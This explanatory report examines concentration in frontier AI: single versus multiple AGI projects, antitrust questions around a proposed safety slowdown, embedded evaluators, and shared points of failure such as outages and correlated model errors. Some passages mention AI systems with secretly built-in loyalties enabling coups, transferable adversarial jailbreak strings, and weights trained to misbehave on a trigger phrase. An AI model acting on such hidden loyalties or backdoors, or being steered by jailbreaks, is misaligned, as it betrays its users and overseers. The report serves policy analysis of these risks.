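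Staff who object to a developer's decisions need somewhere else to work. According to Korinek and Vipra, the founders of Anthropic were OpenAI employees who disagreed with the company's increasingly commercial direction. If there were only one frontier developer, an engineer who resigned would have to leave frontier work, and managers who knew this would risk less by ignoring complaints.

Competition for staff can also improve safety. When new employees joined because of a particular responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and says it works best when the careful company leads, although leading also speeds up the whole field. The evidence is his own account, but the mechanism is plausible. It requires at least one rival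 employer.

The largest worry is the power that companies could gain by controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any cognitive task that a person can. Korinek and Vipra expect a concentrated AGI market to give those companies unprecedented social and political power, and they see competition policy as a check on that power as well as on prices.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought, examines the extreme case of concentration. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and others who could refuse. AI systems that did this work would remove that obstacle. The paper warns about systems loyal only to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that their developers built in, and a small group with exclusive access to the most useful AI abilities, such as hacking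 and military planning.

A developer with a year's lead can spend it on testing or on gaining power that nobody else can match. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of having a leader who would try to gain such power. With five developers, the chance that at least one has such a leader is 23%, but the others can use comparable models to resist. With a sole developer, the chance is 5%, but nobody can resist. More developers therefore make an attempt more likely but less likely to succeed. Rivals offer much less protection against accidents, since a careful rival may be unable to undo the harm.

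### One project or several

Some proposals would deliberately reduce the number of frontier developers to one. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended developing AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Only the consortium would be allowed to build the most advanced AI, and its member countries would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits.

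The international plan would go furthest toward ending the race. Inspectors would have one site to watch closely, and the project could wait without losing to anyone, provided that no country cheated. That is hard to ensure, because a country would gain much more from a secret project when everyone else had stopped. The plan would also replace competition between companies with politics inside the consortium, whose members would have to agree on when a model was safe enough and who could use it.

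Hadshar and Davidson respond to arguments for a single national or allied project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Merging Western developers would end the race among them, but it might intensify the race with China, which could see the merged project as a greater threat. Merging might also make secrets easier to guard, but it would give spies a single, more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging would concentrate power, since the project would have no rivals to limit what it charged, whom it served or how its leaders used it. They lean tentatively against merging, and think making either arrangement safer matters more than choosing between them.

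Who governs a project matters as much as how many projects there are. Forethought has studied Intelsat, the satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a possible model for international AGI governance. The United States had most of the votes at first but needed support from other members for major decisions. A similar arrangement for AI would leave one country very powerful, though less powerful than a purely national project would. In a national project, the government would be both developer and regulator, so oversight would depend on legislators, courts and staff willing to speak up.

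### Agreements between rivals

Developers could agree to be careful together without merging. An essay in Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that it expected to slow or pause frontier development if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This condition is consistent with the race models, in which a company that slows down alone mainly helps its rivals.

On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, because models are now capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures. The same day, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon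 Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the idea.

Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies under section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain competition. They argue that a coordinated slowdown makes paid subscriptions less valuable (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They want an injunction and triple damages (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). Their complaint contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

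The subscribers build their case from public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers say this sequence shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

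Praising a rival's essay is not clearly a promise to do anything. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence that the companies were cooperating, though testing models together would be very different from agreeing on how fast to improve them. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. American courts generally protect such requests, even from companies that hope to gain from the result.

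The harder legal problem comes from *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. An agreement among companies to slow AI development because racing is dangerous relies on much the same argument. Companies can share a method for detecting dangerous behavior without relying on that argument, since each can still compete as hard as it likes.

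Companies may avoid even legal cooperation if they cannot tell what antitrust law allows. Felstead (2025) worries in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action will keep companies from testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources. An earlier essay in Lawfare suggests that Congress could explicitly protect safety work, as it already does for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Miller thinks in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for cooperation than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

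Hanley and Rao oppose the antitrust waiver and called the request a ruse, but they still want safety talks and propose ways to structure them without an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests can be consistent, since a company might want a private agreement only until a law exists. But an exemption might make the law seem less urgent.

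The scope of the antitrust exemption also matters. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Some senators had tried to add an AI exemption to the annual defense bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

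In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether cooperation on safety needed special protection. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed government guidance. The US Department of Justice can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether the department intends to challenge a plan they have submitted. One expert said industries had long used safety as an excuse for standards that kept competitors out. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A third thought developers had already shown they would not protect the public voluntarily, so the government should regulate them in advance.

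Guidance could settle most questions about joint tests, but it could not safely approve a private agreement to limit progress, because the companies making it would be choosing how much competition they faced. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that the company calling for a slower race was already ahead, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A limit set by law would avoid this problem and would also bind companies that had not signed an agreement.

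The law could also give companies a reason to reduce the risk of their work, instead of only fixing one speed of AI development for everyone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes such a regime. Companies might agree to use AI methods that are safer but ten times less efficient, and still move quickly when they had good evidence of safety. But somebody has to judge the risk, which gives a malicious or incompetent government more room to do harm.

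### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Any agreement or law on the pace of AI development needs someone to check that companies comply. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR's staff had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to neither own shares in nor depend on the company they evaluate. Hugging Face might find it harder to claim independence once Nvidia owns it.

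EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* that METR's staff have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But it can make them remove confidential information.

In early November, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers could not judge between them without seeing it.

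The access still produced a public disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An outsider with access only to the finished models could hardly have challenged the company on that point.

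OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. New models come out so often that a report delayed by two months could describe a model OpenAI has already replaced.

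Anthropic said its redactions in the acceleration assessment were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Developers with several close rivals have more to lose from openness. A sole developer would have less commercial reason to hide such evidence, but it would also face less pressure to let evaluators in. A government could partly resolve this conflict between secrecy and oversight by requiring companies to give the full evidence to an agency that must keep it secret, and letting evaluators publish whatever is not sensitive. The agency would also need the power to stop a release, because METR can report a problem to the public but cannot order Anthropic or OpenAI to fix it.

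## Single points of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops or spoils everything that depends on it. Evaluators will miss some of a developer's mistakes, and the harm they do depends partly on how many customers rely on the same model. Economic Policy warns that a market with only one or two AI providers could create single points of failure, exposing society to errors and attacks.

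### Outages, flaws and stolen weights

An AI provider can fail its customers if its service goes down, its model contains a flaw, or someone steals or alters its weights.

An outage is obvious and usually short. The weights survive it, and any working data center that holds a copy can take over. A developer that runs its model in ten data centers is therefore well protected against a fire in one of them.

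Running more copies of a model doesn't protect against a flaw in its weights. Because weights are non-rival, the developer trains them only once, and every copy makes the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 loan officers each misjudge 2% of applications. They will often misjudge different people, so an applicant whom one officer wrongly rejects can try another. A model with the same error rate tends to misjudge the same people at every bank that uses it. But the developer of a hosted model can fix the weights once and replace every copy, while the banks would have to retrain 1,000 officers.

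Someone who steals a model's weights can privately try millions of inputs until one makes the model misbehave, and that input will probably work on every customer's copy. Some attacks also carry over to other developers' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of text that made the models answer harmful requests. The same strings usually worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. One possible reason is that the open models were trained partly on ChatGPT's answers. If so, distillation can pass on weaknesses along with abilities.

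An attacker who can alter the weights might train the model to behave normally until a chosen phrase appears. Developers can guard against this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. The hash changes if anyone edits the file afterward, but it cannot reveal tampering during training.

### Why counting providers is not enough

Suppose a company can use any of three providers, each of which is down 1% of the time. If their outages are independent, all three are down at once one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), or about 32 seconds a year.

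Now suppose that half of each provider's downtime comes from a component that all three use. Let *s* be the share of time that this component is down, *q* the chance that a provider is down for its own reasons the rest of the time, and *n* the number of providers. The chance that all of them are down is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*^*n*.

With *s* and *q* both at about 0.005, the company loses all three providers about one time in 200.

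| Providers | Yearly time with none available, independent outages | Yearly time with none available, half of downtime shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 44 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 44 hours |

When half of the downtime is shared, a second provider halves the company's total loss of service and a third adds almost nothing.

Rival developers share many components. Most use Nvidia's chips, and many rent computing from the same few cloud companies. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) points out that machine-learning developers also share datasets, software libraries such as PyTorch, and the models they build on. Gateways such as OpenRouter are shared too, so a customer with no other route loses access to every model when the gateway fails.

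Outages can also spread between providers that share no infrastructure. If three providers can each handle 100 requests a second and each receives 80, the failure of one could raise the load on each of the others to 120. Demand can shift suddenly. Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* describes an outage in March 2026, when users were leaving ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement to deploy its models in US defense networks.

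### Outages in 2025 and 2026

On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, kept many customers from reaching ChatGPT and Claude, although the models still worked. A change to one of Cloudflare's databases had doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, and the larger file crashed the company's software. The worst disruption lasted about three hours, and full recovery took almost six.

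The main AI services also had several outages of their own in 2026:

| Date | Services affected | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | ChatGPT, Codex and one of OpenAI's services for software developers | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| July 14 | ChatGPT's website | 40 minutes |
| July 25 | ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's service for software developers | 51 minutes, then 34 minutes |
| September 3 | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | 93 minutes when all three had problems |
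| November 23 | All current Claude models | 1 hour 18 minutes |

Many of these outages affected only some users. On July 25, a faulty configuration update disrupted an internal OpenAI service that checks users' identities, so three products failed together (OpenAI, 2026). The November incident affected both small and large Anthropic models (IsAIDownNow, *Claude problems on 23 November 2026*, 2026), so customers who used one Claude model as the backup for another had no backup that morning.

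On September 3, three rival companies had trouble at once. Ticong (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed infrastructure problems. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, blamed an outage at its computing center in Memphis and apologized to its "compute partners". Anthropic rents computing from SpaceX, so the Memphis fault might also explain Claude's problems, but neither company has said so. Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that people switching from Claude had overloaded ChatGPT.

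If the three services were each down 1% of the time and failed independently, it would take about 177 years to accumulate 93 minutes of simultaneous downtime. At 3% each, it would take more than six years. One event is not much evidence, and demand for all three peaks during the same working hours, which could make their failures cluster without a shared component. Still, the event suggests that companies should not rely on the one-in-a-million figure.

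A larger group of outages hit the United States in mid-November 2026. EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026) reports that Microsoft 365 was disrupted for almost 24 hours and that airlines canceled 12,462 flights on November 13 after a Federal Aviation Administration communications network failed. Officials said they had no evidence that the outages were connected. Downdetector, a site that collects complaints about online services, received 6.4 million US reports in a week, and its research chief saw "a bit of a coincidence" (Gioino, 2026, *‘The whole internet screams at once’*).

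The causes of the individual failures support the officials' account. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) reports that a new router may have set off the aviation failure, that JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and that Apple blamed an internal update. Backups add protection, but they can also fail and cause damage. At Workday, which runs payroll for many employers, the backup site wrote to the live databases and corrupted them.

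AI may still have played an indirect part in the outages. Models have found many security flaws, and organizations are hurrying to fix them. Bank executives and the National Security Agency told Congress that these fixes had caused the outages, but Hochstein found explicit evidence of this only at the agency, where a patch slowed an internal network. If rushed patches became a common cause of outages, companies that used no AI could have outages at the same time because AI had found flaws in software they all ran.

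### When everyone uses the same model

Researchers call it a monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field planted with a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm works as intended.

In one hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same group. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own recruiters' ranking or a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use.

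Suppose there are three candidates, worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the average value of a firm's hire is:

| | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses recruiters** | $124,100 | $122,900 |
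| **Firm uses the algorithm** | $127,700 | $123,600 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both choose it, they hire slightly worse people than if both had used recruiters. The firm that hires second has to take the next name on the list its rival used, whereas its own recruiters would have judged the candidates independently.

The loss is about 0.4% in this example and about 4% in another that Kleinberg and Raghavan give. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, both firms gain by sharing it. The result shows that buyers choosing sensibly for themselves can end up with too little variety, but it doesn't show that they usually do.

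Bommasani and colleagues scored how often every system fails the same person, divided by how often that would happen by chance. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, all three would wrongly reject the same 0.1% by chance. If they actually do so for 0.5%, the score is 5.

Researchers trained models on German credit records and US census data to predict, for example, whether a person had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. Both groups were about equally accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test would miss the difference. Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects. In tests on celebrity photographs, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model.

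Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether using different language models avoids the problem. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies.

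In one experiment, language models ranked résumés for up to 20 firms, each of which interviewed its top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not a measure of unfairness.

Similar mistakes also make it harder for one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others gave too much credit to less accurate models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while calculations based on the similarity between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. No way of choosing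 among the 67 answers could have solved those problems. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, and the problems may just have been very hard.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is overstated, though Raghavan was one of the researchers who raised the alarm in 2021. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. A firm that ignores good candidates also gives its rivals a reason to look for them. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model of hiring. Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. If a shared platform stops showing a good candidate after a few recruiters scroll past, nobody may discover the mistake, while separate platforms would give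 the candidate other chances.

The reply about jobs is convincing because the number of jobs is fixed, so one applicant's rejection leaves the job for another. It doesn't apply to medicine, where missing a tumor on one patient's scan does not give another patient a correct diagnosis. If every hospital uses the same model, a second opinion may repeat the first one's error.

### What financial authorities fear

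Banks could suffer from shared outages and shared mistakes. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, listed four main risks in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024): dependence on a few outside suppliers, traders acting alike, cyberattacks, and models that banks do not understand or govern well.

The Bank of England warned in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) that relying on a few AI suppliers could endanger the whole system if one of them failed and banks could not switch quickly. It also worried that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many banks to misjudge the same risk. If a model underestimates flood risk, every bank that uses it will lend too cheaply on flood-prone houses, and they will all take losses after the same storm. Holding more capital would help the banks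 survive those losses, but a second data center would not, because it would run the same model.

An earlier survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the three most common suppliers in each category made up 44% of the AI model suppliers that firms named and 73% of the cloud suppliers. Clouds are generally more concentrated than models, and regulators have started with them. The European Union's first list of critical technology suppliers to finance, published in November 2025, includes 19 companies, among them the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Leaving out the two model developers is reasonable as long as banks mainly use models through those clouds, but regulating a cloud company's reliability does not reveal errors in the models it hosts.

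### One strong provider or several weaker ones

A single large provider can afford better engineers, more spare capacity and stronger security than several small ones. Some evidence suggests that size and reliability can improve together. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that the typical number of daily complaints about ChatGPT fell from 2,157 in April 2025 to 1,166 a year later, while OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. But growth doesn't guarantee reliability, as Claude received 314,996 complaints in the first three months of 2026 while its use grew quickly.

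Suppose one AI provider is down 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. Three other providers, which fail independently and would each serve a third of customers, are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. The average customer has much less downtime with the single provider. But all customers lose service at once for nine hours a year with the single provider, and for only 32 seconds with the three. People who use AI to draft emails can wait, so they should prefer the single provider, but emergency call centers in neighboring cities should prefer the three because they can cover for one another only if they do not all fail at once.

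Adding providers protects customers from outages, but each extra developer raises the chance that at least one fails to protect its weights, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The risk of accidents rises in the same way. Extra providers protect against shared flaws only to the extent that their models differ.

A government order can cause a longer outage than any technical fault in the table above. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026 after a US directive, customers lost the model for nearly three weeks. A company that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it, since nobody else can switch off a copy on the company's own machines. Customers who use an open model through a hosting company could also switch to another host if the first one failed.

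The drawback of an open model is that nobody can recall it. Suppose 10,000 companies run one with a serious flaw, and 70% install the corrected version within a month. The other 3,000 still run the flawed one, and attackers can learn from the correction what to look for. If the model has a dangerous ability, such as hacking, the developer cannot withdraw that ability at all. A hosted provider can change its model for every customer on the same day, but a bad update reaches them all just as quickly.

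Many companies can use a hosted model for most work and keep an open one from another developer for emergencies. Ticong recommends testing this plan by temporarily taking away the main model. Employees should be able to finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer.
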